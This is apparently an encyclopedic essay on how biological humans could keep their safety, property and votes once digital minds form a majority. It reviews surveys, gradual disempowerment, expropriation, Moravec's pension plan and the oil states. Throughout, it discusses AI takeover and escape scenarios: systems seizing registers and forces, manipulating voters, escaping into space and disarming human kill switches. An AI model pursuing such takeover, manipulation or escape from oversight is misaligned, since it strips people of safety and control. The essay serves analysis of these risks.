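# The security of biological humans among a majority of digital minds

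## Why human security becomes a problem in a digital majority

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers. If such minds become cheap to make, they could outnumber humans, creating a digital majority, and surpass them in ability. The problem of human security is how people in that world would stay alive, keep their property and influence their government. Roboticists, economists, philosophers and legal scholars have written about this problem since the 1990s, drawing on theory and on the history of groups that had wealth but not power.

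In broad outline, human citizens in this scenario still own much of the land, company shares and government debt, because they or their parents owned these things before digital minds became the majority. Few of them work, since a digital mind does nearly any job better and for less. Digital minds design the chips, run the ports, draft the contracts and staff the police. They far outnumber people, a data centre can add thousands more in an afternoon, and some run so fast that they do years' worth of thinking in a week. The humans have become rentiers, who live on income from property rather than work. Whether they stay rich, or even alive, depends on what reasons the digital minds have to keep paying them.

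### Digital minds and how fast they could multiply

A digital mind is either an AI that engineers build from scratch, for instance by training a machine-learning system on large amounts of data, or an emulation, which they would make by scanning a particular human brain and reproducing its structure in software. An emulation would presumably start with that person's memories, loyalties and habits of obeying the law. An AI built from scratch would start with whatever aims its training produced, which could be close to human aims or very far from them.

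Human populations grow slowly because each new worker takes nine months of pregnancy and many years of upbringing. Digital populations could grow faster, according to Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), because anyone with spare hardware can copy a fully trained mind exactly, and firms can keep building hardware for as long as the extra minds' work pays for it. Growth that would take humans several centuries could then happen within a fraction of one human lifetime. A digital mind is probably also cheaper to maintain, since it needs electricity and a share of a machine rather than food, housing and clean air. Processors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that humanlike digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware.

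The best available evidence on how soon this might happen is a survey, though it needs careful reading. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, questioned 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 who claimed no specific expertise. For the survey, a digital mind had to be capable of subjective experience and have at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human, meaning the capacity to gain or suffer in ways that matter morally. The median estimates were a 20% chance that someone would create such a mind by 2030, 50% by 2050, and 73% at any time. Respondents thought a machine-learning system was most likely to come first (median 50%, compared with 15% for a brain simulation).

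Caviola and Saad then asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how long it would take for the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds to match that of different numbers of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two years for a million, five years for a billion and ten years for a trillion. The means were far higher because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries. For a billion humans, the mean was 89.2 years, even after excluding everyone who answered "never".

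One argument for the short estimates is that the computers that trained the first digital mind could switch to running copies of it. Another is the rapid growth of computing. If a digital mind needs about 10^15 operations per second, a common estimate for the human brain, then a trillion of them need 10^27. Computing power for training AI systems was growing 4.6-fold a year and the efficiency of algorithms threefold, a combined growth of nearly fourteenfold. The 4.6-fold figure covers computing used to train AI systems, so it is only a loose guide to growth in the world's whole stock of computers. Respondents listed energy, capital, weak demand and government limits as reasons the growth in digital minds could be slower. In one scenario, people made a million digital minds without noticing, then realised what they had done and stopped, so the number did not reach a billion until hundreds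 of years later.

These numbers measure welfare capacity rather than headcount or power. A single mind with a thousand times the human capacity for joy and pain would count as a thousand humans but might control nothing. With some eight billion people alive, a billion human equivalents would not be a majority. On the median answers, digital minds would overtake humans in total welfare capacity between the fifth year and the tenth. Most respondents had ties to communities that already take digital minds seriously, such as effective altruism and AI safety, and Caviola and Saad warn that this may have tilted the results. The survey is decent evidence that people who have thought about the subject consider a sudden change a real possibility, but poor evidence for any particular date.

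### What people could lose

Bodily safety, property and political influence usually go together in prosperous democracies, but a person can lose any one of them and keep the others.

People can lose influence without their living conditions getting worse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this relative disempowerment. People keep their wealth, and may even grow richer through shares or public payments, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. Crime might fall and public services improve. Elections would still take place, but officials would rely on AI systems to advise on the law, write it and apply it, and a human vote would change very little.

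Humans could lose their property and still be safe and able to vote. A legislature could tax away every human fortune and pay each former owner a comfortable pension. The former owners would then live on an allowance whose size others set.

Bodily safety is the least obvious case, because we expect a rich person with a vote to be able to stay alive. Kulveit and colleagues also describe absolute disempowerment, in which humans struggle to meet basic needs inside a very wealthy economy. AI-run firms might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers might stop making goods that only humans use. This could happen without anyone taking away humans' savings or voting rights. Their savings would no longer buy enough food, and those who voted for relief would be outvoted because humans are a minority.

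An arrangement that protects humans' property may do nothing for their safety, and one that guarantees their safety may require them to give up political influence.

### What protects ordinary people now

People who own little and command no troops are still fairly secure in much of the world. This is roughly because others need their work and care what happens to them, and because they can vote and resist.

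The need for human work may matter most, and it is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending about 70%. Wages pay for most of that spending. Firms therefore have to please people as customers and compete for them as workers. Governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need pushed rulers to extend schooling and political rights. They point to states that live on oil revenue as a partial test, since governments that do not depend on taxing their citizens' work tend to be less answerable to those citizens.

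Economists call this dependence complementarity. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) give the example that hammers lose value when there are too few hands to use them, while hands gain value as hammers multiply. Digital minds would end this dependence because machines could also do the work of the hands. If producers keep adding digital minds until the wage of an additional one just covers its running cost, wages for everyone who does the same work fall towards that cost. Shulman and Bostrom note that this may be too little for a human to live on. Humans would then need income from what they own instead of from work, and high average wealth would not support those who own nothing. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to keep increasing inequality in favour of those who hold capital. People without capital would struggle to support themselves long before anyone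 threatened the property of the rest.

The vote also fails to protect humans. One person, one vote works as a protection partly because nobody can manufacture voters. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change that rule or regulate the making of minds. Denying digital minds the right to vote would preserve the human majority among voters, but it is unlikely to keep humans safe, because the more numerous and more capable part of the population would have no lawful way to press its claims.

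Resistance includes strikes, riots and revolution, as well as the refusal of soldiers and police to fire on a crowd of their fellow citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all these forms of resistance, because automated forces might not refuse to fire and governments could use better surveillance to stop a protest before it forms.

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) offers a formal model of how rulers might respond. Workers decide whether to revolt without knowing exactly how strong the regime is. A revolt succeeds if enough of them join, and the owners of capital then lose it permanently. Automation raises the share of income that goes to capital and so makes revolt more likely. A government acting for the owners can hold automation back, buy the workers off with public goods, or repress them. Buying them off costs more as automation widens the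 gap between owners and workers, while repression costs a fixed proportion of output. Past some point repression is therefore cheaper, unless the threat of revolt is so weak that a small payment is enough to deal with it. In a version that begins with a democracy, the growth of capital eventually leads the owners to back a coup.

This theory is about human workers and human owners, not digital minds, and its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about costs. Acemoglu and colleagues justify that assumption by the expense of an army and police trained and willing to put down protest. Automated forces would presumably cost less and be more willing, which would strengthen the result. The exception for weak threats offers little comfort, because owners in the model redistribute only because they fear revolt, and people who pose no threat would get nothing.

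Humans could also be in the position of either the workers or the owners in the model, depending on whether they own property. The digital workforce might revolt against human owners, and it has the numbers and the skill to do so. The owners would need the help of other digital minds to put down such a revolt.

The remaining protection is care, which people give even to infants, the dying and patients in a coma, who can neither work nor threaten anybody. Unlike the other protections, it does not depend on bargaining power. Shulman and Bostrom write that ethical schemes that weight each party's interests by its bargaining power come close to "might makes right" and are no guide for anyone who wants to help the vulnerable regardless of what they can offer. How a digital majority affects care depends on what the digital minds want, not merely on how many there are. Bostrom and Shulman think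 that engineers will eventually be able to shape and inspect the motives of AIs. Exact copying could even make goodwill towards humans more durable than it is among humans, whose children do not always share their parents' sympathies. But Bostrom and Shulman expect that, without regulation, the values of the minds that reproduce fastest will override those of existing governments and electorates, and minds that spend resources on humans may not be the fastest.

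Property would be humans' main asset, but it protects them only as long as others honour their claims to it. Expropriation (taking property without full payment) can happen by force, by vote, through taxation or through bad bargains that the owners themselves accept. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if wars, revolutions and expropriations keep happening at their historical rate, but on digital rather than biological timescales, a human would have to live through an implausible number of them. Suppose a country has such an upheaval once a century and events now run a hundred times faster. A person would face about seventy in seventy years. Even if human property had a 90% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving all seventy would be well under one in a thousand. The real speed-up may be much smaller, since armies and factories do not move as fast as digital minds think, and Bostrom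 and Shulman also think AI could make institutions far more stable than any so far. Still, a level of security that seems ample to a landowner today might be quite inadequate for a human living off property in a digital majority.

### Many digital minds or one

Most proposals for protecting humans assume that there will be many digital minds with differing aims. Trade protects the weaker party only if the stronger one cannot just take the goods, usually because others would object. Courts work only if the parties prefer a judgment to a fight. A minority can ally with one faction against another, and owners of every kind may defend one another's property rights because they fear for their own.

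If a single system controlled the factories, the weapons and the courts, humans would have no rival buyer to turn to and no faction to join. The system would have no use for property law, because it would have nobody to dispute with, and nobody could punish it for breaking a promise. Constitutional guarantees, trade agreements and reserved territory would last only as long as it chose to respect them. Care is the only one of people's current protections that would remain, so human safety would depend on what the system wanted, and the time to influence that is before it takes control.

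We cannot tell which of these worlds we are in just by counting minds. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copying an AI whose goals do not refer to itself (for example, "this forest should survive" rather than "I should survive") produces a population with identical motives. A billion such copies might act as one political agent. They might also be hard to deter, since the law relies on individuals fearing punishment and a copy may not mind being deleted if the others carry on.

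One agent can also come to dominate a world that began with many. Bostrom and Shulman think that rivals may prefer racing to outgrow each other, especially by claiming resources in space, to fighting a destructive war immediately, and that coercion becomes easier and more attractive once one of them has won. Much probably depends on the takeoff, the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far above it. A slow takeoff gives several groups of systems time to become highly capable together, while in a fast one whoever is a few months ahead may stay ahead permanently. Even a lasting balance of power among digital minds would not be enough to make humans safe, because the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe can result from many separate decisions to use cheaper and better machines, without a conspiracy or a single ruler.

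## How humans could lose their property: force, votes, taxes and consent

Humans who live off property in a society of mostly digital minds could lose it to an army, a legislature or a tax office, or have to spend it as food prices rise. They could also hand over control of it themselves. In most of these cases, the last good chance to stop the loss comes early, while humans still look secure.

### Seizure by force

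A group of digital minds, a government with automated police and soldiers, or a few humans who command such forces could seize people's property. Shares, bank balances and land titles are entries in registers, so whoever controls the registers and the police can reassign them within hours. A ruler who seizes a business today risks driving away the people who know how to run it. If digital minds ran the farms and factories and did not care who owned them, production would continue after a seizure, and taking property by force would be more profitable than it usually has been.

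High ability alone is not enough to seize property by force. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) asks that any account of catastrophe separately explain what failure starts it, how it spreads, why the safeguards do not hold and why nobody can recover afterwards. The safeguards against a seizure of property include officers who can refuse an order, rival forces that might intervene, and duplicate registers in independent hands. Humans could stop a seizure while they still staff the forces or choose which systems command them. Once automated forces obey whoever is seizing the property, only other digital minds could help.

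### A lawful vote

Voters could take the same property without violence. A legislature could give digital minds the right to vote, and their numbers could then grow by copying until they pass whatever threshold the law sets. A party could win office by promising to cap private fortunes, buy owners out below market value or cancel the government debt that humans hold. The courts and police would enforce the new law like any other.

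Digital minds might not use a majority to take human property. Workers outnumber pensioners today and could vote to take pensioners' savings. They hold back partly because they expect to grow old themselves, care about their parents, and would find it hard to organise against people with money and influence. But an AI built from scratch will never become a biological human and may feel no affection for one, and copies of a single mind would have little trouble organising. Emulations might be kinder, at least at first, since they would remember having human families.

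*How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a scheme for corporations run by AIs and relies on politics to prevent human disempowerment. Humans would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and they could redistribute the gains to people who lose their jobs. This works only while digital minds cannot vote or otherwise control the government. Humans would therefore need to guard against a hostile vote before digital minds get the franchise, when those minds may still be few and the danger remote.

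Human voters could also take property from human owners. Most people own little, and after losing their wages they would have good reason to tax capital heavily. Such taxes would help the typical person, but they would also make everyone's income depend on the state. A later digital majority could then cut off that income with a single budget.

### Taxes that idle owners cannot pay

A tax can ruin human owners even if it treats everybody alike and nobody intends any harm. The nineteenth-century economist Henry George wanted governments to tax land at its rental value, whatever the owner did with it. If most minds were digital, that value would depend on what digital minds could do with the space. According to an argument from internet forums, if an ordinary flat could hold several hundred server racks, its rental value would be whatever the servers' operators would pay, which might be far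 more than a human tenant could afford. A tax on matter could even charge people for the carbon in their own bodies.

Several hundred racks is an exaggeration. A standard rack covers about 0.7 square metres, so a flat of 70 square metres would hold at most a hundred, with no room to walk between them. But the argument still holds as long as the space would earn much more with servers in it than its human occupant can pay.

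The reply is that the occupant's investments would grow too. A person with shares in the whole economy gets richer as digital minds expand it, even without working, and can pay the tax out of the gains. Suppose server operators would pay $200,000 a year for the flat and the government charges the resident that full amount in tax. At a 30% annual return, a resident with $1 million invested earns $300,000 and can stay, while one with $200,000 invested earns $60,000 and has to leave. The reply works for people who have enough invested, provided the tax bill grows more slowly than their investments. Others could move to places that digital minds have no use for, if any remain.

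The reply is weaker against a deliberate increase in the tax, because the legislature sets the rate. A digital majority that is indifferent to humans could gain by raising land taxes until the humans give up their land. Many digital owners would have little reason to fear that the same tax could later be turned on them, because a data centre, unlike a bungalow, earns enough to pay a high tax on its site. Humans would need to secure exemptions for homes and farmland when legislators first write the tax, while human voters still decide elections.

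### Rising prices

Humans could also lose everything they own through ordinary sales. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI-run firms could outbid other humans for land and energy. If that happened, human owners would be selling willingly to whoever offered more.

Whether savings can keep up is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that wealth W earns a return of r a year, and that subsistence cost, which is what it costs to keep one human alive for a year, is c and grows at a rate of g. Over a year the owner earns rW and spends c. To be secure for good, the owner needs what is left, rW − c, to make the fortune grow at least as fast as the bills, so it must be at least gW. Rearranging gives:

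W ≥ c/(r − g)

Suppose a person's living costs are c = $20,000 in the first year and their savings earn r = 30% a year. If costs rise by g = 20% a year, the person needs $20,000/0.10, or $200,000, to cover them forever. If costs rise by 29% a year, the person needs $20,000/0.01, or $2 million. If g equals or exceeds r, no sum lasts forever.

Someone with too little money might not notice for a long time. If g is 20% and the owner starts with $150,000, the fortune would grow for thirteen years, to about $625,000, and then run out in the eighteenth year.

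Humans do not live forever, so their wealth has to last only a limited time, which makes the result a little less severe. If costs and wealth both grow at 30% a year, $2 million lasts 130 years. But if costs grow at 40% while wealth still grows at 30%, paying for just seventy years takes about $36 million.

A household could also run short of money if only one of its costs rises quickly. Automated production should make clothes, medicine and building work cheaper, so most of the household's costs might stay flat or fall. But digital minds also want land and energy, so those could become more expensive. Suppose that $18,000 of the $20,000 budget stays flat and the other $2,000, for land and energy, rises by 29% a year. The household would need $60,000 of wealth to cover the flat costs and $200,000 to cover land and energy, so a tenth of its budget would require more than three quarters of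 its wealth.

In the same formula, an annual wealth tax of 9% would cut r from 30% to 21%. With costs rising by 20% a year, this would increase the necessary fortune from $200,000 to $2 million. Human investors may also earn less than the average return if faster traders take some of their gains or new kinds of capital grow faster than the kinds they own.

Humans could protect themselves against rising prices by owning the things they need. A person with farmland and solar panels can ignore the price of food and power. A land tax would undo this protection, because it charges the owner based on what the land could earn if someone else used it. Humans would have to buy or reserve land while it is still cheap relative to their savings, and no particular event would mark their last chance to do so.

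### Losing control without a seizure

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose control without anyone seizing it, once economies, states and cultures no longer depend on them.

In the economy, firms that keep humans in their decisions lose business to firms that don't, so managers who would rather keep them must give in or fail. As the state comes to depend on taxes from AI profits instead of wages, officials have less reason to listen to citizens. In culture, ideologies that killed their followers or made them unproductive have tended to die out with them. If AI systems write most of what people read and also keep them company, ideas that harm humans can spread without that limit.

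Changes in one area make changes in the others harder to resist. Firms can spend their growing profits on lobbying and on persuading the public that handing over more decisions is sensible, and the resulting laws increase their profits further. Voters who turn to the state to protect their incomes find that it depends on those same firms. Eventually, humans might still legally own their shares but have no say in what the companies do or how much they pay out.

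This could start before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that humans will first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. If the assistants pull a team's work away from human values and the team still wins because it is faster, important work could drift from those values even with a human nominally in charge.

Rulers who do not need their people's work may still keep them comfortable, though the evidence from oil-funded states is mixed. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman, both high-income countries, spend heavily on citizens who have little political power. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses these two countries and Venezuela to argue that governments must pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to look after citizens, but its claim that most citizens of all three live in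 abject poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman.

The critical essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that human wages will vanish but disputes that humans will lose their wealth and power as a result. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, rapid copying may push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and if it doesn't, humans can tax them at more than half. People could have AI advisers invest for them. On this view humans as a group stay rich, although a small fraction of them hold most of the wealth. The essay also argues that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would have honest advice from their AI systems and few others to coordinate with, so it is hard to see why they would let themselves lose power. The critic guesses that, if AIs do what people want, a world in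 which every human loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI. This number comes from a set of rough notes and deserves little weight.

Defenders of the paper reply that dependence on capital is itself a danger, because a person who has only savings, unlike a worker, cannot earn a living if she loses them. They add that someone can keep formal power but lose real control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, though he has no say in how the government spends it. But Parliament's side fought a civil war and executed Charles I, and James II later lost his throne, so the example fits open conflict at least as well as gradual decline.

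Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also finds conflict missing from *Gradual Disempowerment*. The feedback in that paper only makes things worse, whereas people who see a threat coming usually organise against it, and the expectation of powerful AI might cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Such resistance could preserve human influence, or it could give somebody a reason to use force. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* overstates how well today's institutions serve humans. If so, societies may already be poor at noticing and correcting a decline.

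The critics are more persuasive on whether all humans would lose power, but the answer would matter little to most people. If a few hundred owners hold nearly everything, the other eight billion people are insecure whether or not those owners are human. Sienicki and Sienicki's work suggests that delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have no realistic way to restore their control. Humans can still prevent this as long as they can replace the systems they rely on and their institutions can reverse earlier decisions.

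### Freedom for digital minds that ask for it

People may knowingly give up control. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* presents this as the default outcome even if each AI does what its user wants, because users will keep granting AIs more power. Caviola, who surveyed digital-minds experts with Saad, suggests people may also do so for moral reasons.

Caviola distinguishes digital minds that are content to serve from those that want to run their own lives. People might create the second kind on purpose. Some customers would find a companion insincere if it did not mind being owned, a convincing copy of a dead relative would have the relative's wish for freedom, and anyone who uploaded their own mind would want to stay free. Engineers could also create such desires by accident when they build systems to pursue long projects. If people come to see these minds as conscious, refusing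 their requests may look like slavery. Voters might then grant them pay, property, contracts and eventually the vote. A court could grant them rights before voters do by interpreting existing law to cover these minds, and taking the rights back would be difficult.

Property rights alone might not make most digital minds rich, because copying would hold down their wages, but some could come to own important firms. If digital minds could also vote, they could govern. Even if they shared human values, they might decide that supporting humans takes too many resources. The resources that keep one person well could perhaps support a vast number of digital lives, which would give a mind that cares about total welfare a reason to use them that way. Caviola compares humans to an imaginary group of people whose good lives would cost a trillion dollars to secure, and whom the rest of society might humanely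 phase out. Digital minds might still protect humans out of respect, family feeling or obedience to law, especially if this took only a tiny share of their resources.

Caviola is very unsure how plausible this is, and people today doubt that AIs can be conscious. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected that within a decade of the first digital minds, about half of citizens would favour giving them basic protection from harm and about a third would favour wider civil rights. That would leave full citizenship well short of majority support, but opinion could change quickly once people live alongside digital minds that argue for their own rights.

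Humans have the most freedom to decide before anyone creates minds that want independence. After that, refusing those minds rights could seriously wrong beings that can suffer, and it would give a growing and capable population a reason to fight.

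## Moravec's plan of 1993: robots without votes, humans on pensions

In *The Age of Robots*, Hans Moravec (1993), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a plan for human retirement. It relies on engineers building only digital minds that do not want freedom, so that people never have to refuse it to them. Moravec expected robots with general human competence between 2030 and 2040, and companies with no human staff by about 2050. Those companies would fund a pension for every human, and only humans would vote.

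### A pension from birth

Moravec begins by noting that hairdressers and actors can buy food because farm and factory workers spend part of their wages on haircuts and plays. Robots on the farms and in the factories would spend nothing on either, so money would pile up in the companies and, at the extreme, warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford. Shareholders would escape this, because a company can replace its workers but not its owners. Everyone else would scrape a living by serving the shareholders, much as townspeople once served feudal lords. Moravec doubts that a majority with votes and plenty of free time would accept this.

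Moravec's remedy extends the American Social Security system, which taxes workers to pay retirees. He expected the government to add money from general taxes as the population aged. The government could increase this funding by taxing robot companies, and gradually lower the pension age until people received pensions from birth.

Tax would be the companies' biggest expense, and most of their income would come from human customers. Moravec expects competition for those customers to keep the companies attentive to what humans want. But the only real power most humans would have over the companies is the power to tax them. The companies would need human customers mainly because they have tax bills to pay. If they pay $100 in tax and humans spend that $100 on their products, the companies as a group have the same money as before and fewer goods. If the tax stopped, they could trade with one another,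 and humans without shares would have nothing to spend.

Moravec sees limits even to that power. He expects large countries to give way to small "tribes", each taxing companies that operate worldwide, and a tribe that taxes too heavily will drive the companies away. He treats this as a lesson in keeping taxes modest, but it also means that tribes could undercut one another's tax rates, leaving pensions far below what the companies are able to pay.

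### How the companies were to stay obedient

Moravec sees no reason to give robots the vote, which he calls one of the few advantages humans will keep. He admits this is bondage but has few qualms about it. Enslaving a human takes force because humans inherit needs of their own, whereas engineers can build a robot to enjoy serving, as evolution did with worker ants. Shulman and Bostrom, among others, have since looked for ways to share votes with digital minds. Caviola's warning that engineers may accidentally create a wish for independence also applies to Moravec's robots.

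The main safeguard is to shape the companies' motives. In Moravec's design, powerful modules reason, simulate and plan, while much simpler ones mark each possible outcome as good or bad. Humans would require the simple modules to contain the whole of corporate law, including human rights, with weights to settle conflicts between rules. A company built this way would obey the law because of its own values rather than fear of a fine, and would close down rather than break it. Moravec concedes that companies would sometimes find creative readings of the rules, so humans would have to spend some time tuning them to follow the spirit of the law as well.

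Such a law would be hard to write well. A company ordered never to reduce a pension might keep it at the same number of dollars while prices doubled, and somebody would have to notice and rewrite the rule. The design also assumes that motives sit in a small part of the machine that people can read and edit. In present machine-learning systems, training shapes aims and abilities together in one network, so there is no separate module in which to write the law.

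Moravec expects a few companies to go wrong anyway, through accident, malice or some unforeseen interaction. "Police" clauses in the core law would therefore oblige lawful companies to act together against an outlaw, first by refusing it services and if necessary by force. Anti-trust clauses would limit collusion and make any company that grew too large divide into competitors. The police clauses depend on the anti-trust clauses, because an outlaw that already owned 60% of the world's machines might beat all the other companies combined.

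Both kinds of clause deal with companies that fail one at a time. Every company would carry the same core law, so they would all share any mistake in it, and the ones with police duties would see nothing wrong. Splitting a large company might not help much either, if the halves are copies with the same aims.

There is also a danger from humans. In practice a few officials, rather than the voters Moravec describes, would edit the companies' motives and hire the force, and they could turn the companies on everybody else. Moravec sees part of this problem, and wants clauses that limit the powers companies can sell to people. He would also bar humans from turning themselves into powerful machines on Earth. Anyone who did so would lose their pension, vote, police protection and right to live on the planet, and would receive a severance payment large enough to start a homestead in space.

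### Shares instead of a pension

Moravec also reports an alternative from James Albus, who led automation research at the US National Bureau of Standards. Albus suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industry. People who squandered their stock could work for others, and the rest would live on the income.

Albus's own paper, printed in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* (1982), is less definite. It lists employee share plans, individuals who own robots as a business, and semi-public mutual funds as possible ways to spread ownership. Albus thought that owning the equivalent of one or two robots would make anybody financially independent. An industrial robot then cost $30,000 to $80,000 installed, so that stake would have been worth roughly $30,000 to $160,000. But he also expected robots to become steadily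 cheaper to make, and a machine that anyone can buy cheaply will not earn its owner much for long. A stake in the whole economy, including its land, would therefore be safer than one in robots.

Unlike stock, which is property, the pension is a promise that the government renews each year. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) sort the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital itself. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robotics that can do essentially all human work.) Their ordering does not settle which claims would survive if the state stopped needing its citizens, but each kind would have to be attacked in its own way.

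| Arrangement | What each person has | How a state that no longer needs its people could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from robot owners, who each give on condition that the others do | It need do nothing, because the owners can simply stop |
| Basic income, including Moravec's pension | A regular payment, and a vote on the laws that fund it | Cut the payment, or let prices outrun it |
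| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from shares that the state owns | Keep the dividends |
| Basic capital | Shares in the person's own name | Seize the shares or tax them away |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Shares, and a device that shuts down the owner's machines | Disable or capture the switches first |

Shares solve one of Moravec's problems, because shareholders receive dividends wherever the company moves. A tribe that owned part of a company would therefore lose less by driving it away. Individual shares are also harder to take quietly than a pension, because the state would have to confiscate them, whereas it can take away a pension by not paying it. The security of shares still depends on the security of the registers that record them.

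Humans could use kill switches without relying on a court. Trammell and Ho compare them to a strike, in which workers "switch off" their labour, and they admit that devices able to destroy vital infrastructure would carry immense risks. The threat would work only while the machines could not disconnect the switches and no other machines could do their work. It would also give digital minds a strong motive to disarm their owners.

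Where Albus's trusts fall in the table depends on who controls them. If the government appoints the trustees, they are close to a sovereign wealth fund. In *Citizen Capitalism*, Belinfanti proposes a national fund that gives each participating citizen one share and a shareholder's vote, which is closer to basic capital. The newsletter Forward Future reports that US Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill along similar lines that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, collected in stock, and pay the public dividends from that stock.

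People could also turn a generous pension into property over time. Trammell and Ho point out that they could spend a basic income on shares or farms, though many might save too little because they trusted the next payment to arrive. Those who wanted the protection of owning property would have to buy it while the payments were still generous.

### The oil states

As evidence that such a society could work, Moravec cites Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil supplied the money and foreign workers did the work that robots would do in his plan. He describes free health care and education, undemanding government jobs, and welfare for those without such jobs, all within a single generation. The comparison supports him as far as comfort is concerned.

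The Gulf states differ from Moravec's plan in who holds political power. Moravec's pensioners control the government that pays them, while most Gulf citizens have to rely on their rulers' willingness to go on paying. The Saudi king appoints the members of the national consultative council. In the Emirates, voters selected by the rulers choose half the members of an advisory council, and the rulers appoint the rest. Kuwait had an elected parliament that could question ministers and block laws, but the emir suspended it in 2024. The Gulf shows that such an arrangement can last for decades, but it provides little evidence about whether pensioners can keep control of their government.

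Foreigners make up about nine in ten residents of the Emirates and two in three in Kuwait, so citizens there are already a rich minority living among a majority without votes. The state can deport a foreign worker who makes trouble, but it could hardly deport the digital minds that ran its ports and police. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, a coalition of foreign armies drove the invaders out, whereas humans living among a digital majority would have no outside army to call on.

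Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, give a reason to expect a worse outcome than in the Gulf states. They start from the resource curse, the tendency of states that live on oil or minerals to neglect their people. A state that lived on AI would have even less reason to look after its people because oil, unlike AI, needs some human workers and eventually runs out.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how far the results can differ. Both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat from the 1970s onwards. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog showing that deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers buying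 their people off with welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during an armed rebellion. If that explanation is right, automated surveillance and drones would remove the reason for the welfare. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who has bought people off can always go back to repressing them.

Norway is the best counter-example. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, and its people have benefited. *The Intelligence Curse* attributes this to good government before the oil, as Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service since 1905. It also cites research finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. This favours Moravec's order of events, in which voters are in charge before the robot money arrives.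 But oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, against 75% in Saudi Arabia, so Norway still needs its people to work and pay tax. Its experience therefore doesn't show whether voters could keep control of a state that needed neither, as Moravec's plan requires.

Trammell and Ho suggest that arguments of this kind may be too fatalistic, because every developed country already supports large numbers of disabled and elderly people whose work it does not need. Those people can vote. Moravec's pensioners could too, and they would have good reason to defend the pension, since they would all live on it. But their votes would protect them only as long as the companies carried out what the voters decided.

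### Controlling abler minds

Moravec gives some of the best reasons to doubt that human voters would keep control of the companies. He expects companies to win customers by building ever more accurate models of human psychology and steering people with subtle cues, which he compares to adults handling toddlers. Those customers are also the voters who set the companies' taxes and adjust the laws. A company could persuade them to lower its tax without breaking any rule. A law against such persuasion would help only if humans could tell when it was happening. They could ask another company's machines for advice, but that company would pay the same tax and have the same reason to want it lowered.

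Human control would weaken further beyond Earth. High taxes on large, dangerous plants, together with the need for ambitious research, would push companies into the solar system. If a parent company failed, its space divisions would keep operating on their own. Moravec calls these divisions "Exes", a name he also gives to humans who left to become machines. Ex-companies would redesign themselves without direction from voters, and the laws built into them would matter less and less.

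He also expects the frontier to develop faster than Earth. If the space economy began at 1% of Earth's and grew by 30% a year while Earth's grew by 10%, it would overtake Earth's within 28 years and be more than forty times as large after 50 years. Moravec suggests extending the police clauses into a planetary defence, but the defenders would be developing more slowly than any attackers from space. He writes that an entity that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be eaten, and this may be the routine fate of humans who stay on Earth too long before becoming Exes themselves.

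Moravec is hopeful because ex-companies would probably keep much of corporate law, and because beings with very long lives and memories would do better if others trusted them. He also thinks their basic principles would change slowly and that the more effective ones would spread. But an ex-company could deal honestly with all the others and still take over a planet of pensioners who had nothing to trade.

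Moravec did not regard this as a disaster. By his 1998 book *Robot*, according to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), he was describing companies that people owned "only nominally" and musing that humans might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or pets. He thought of the machines as humanity's children and was content for them to inherit. Under his plan, biological humans stay secure only if voters keep correcting minds that are more capable than they are and still improving, for as long as there are humans. If voters lost that control, they could do little to regain it, since most of them would own no capital, make nothing the companies needed, and have no force except what they hired from the companies.

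## Hanson's forecast: humans as retirees in an economy of emulations

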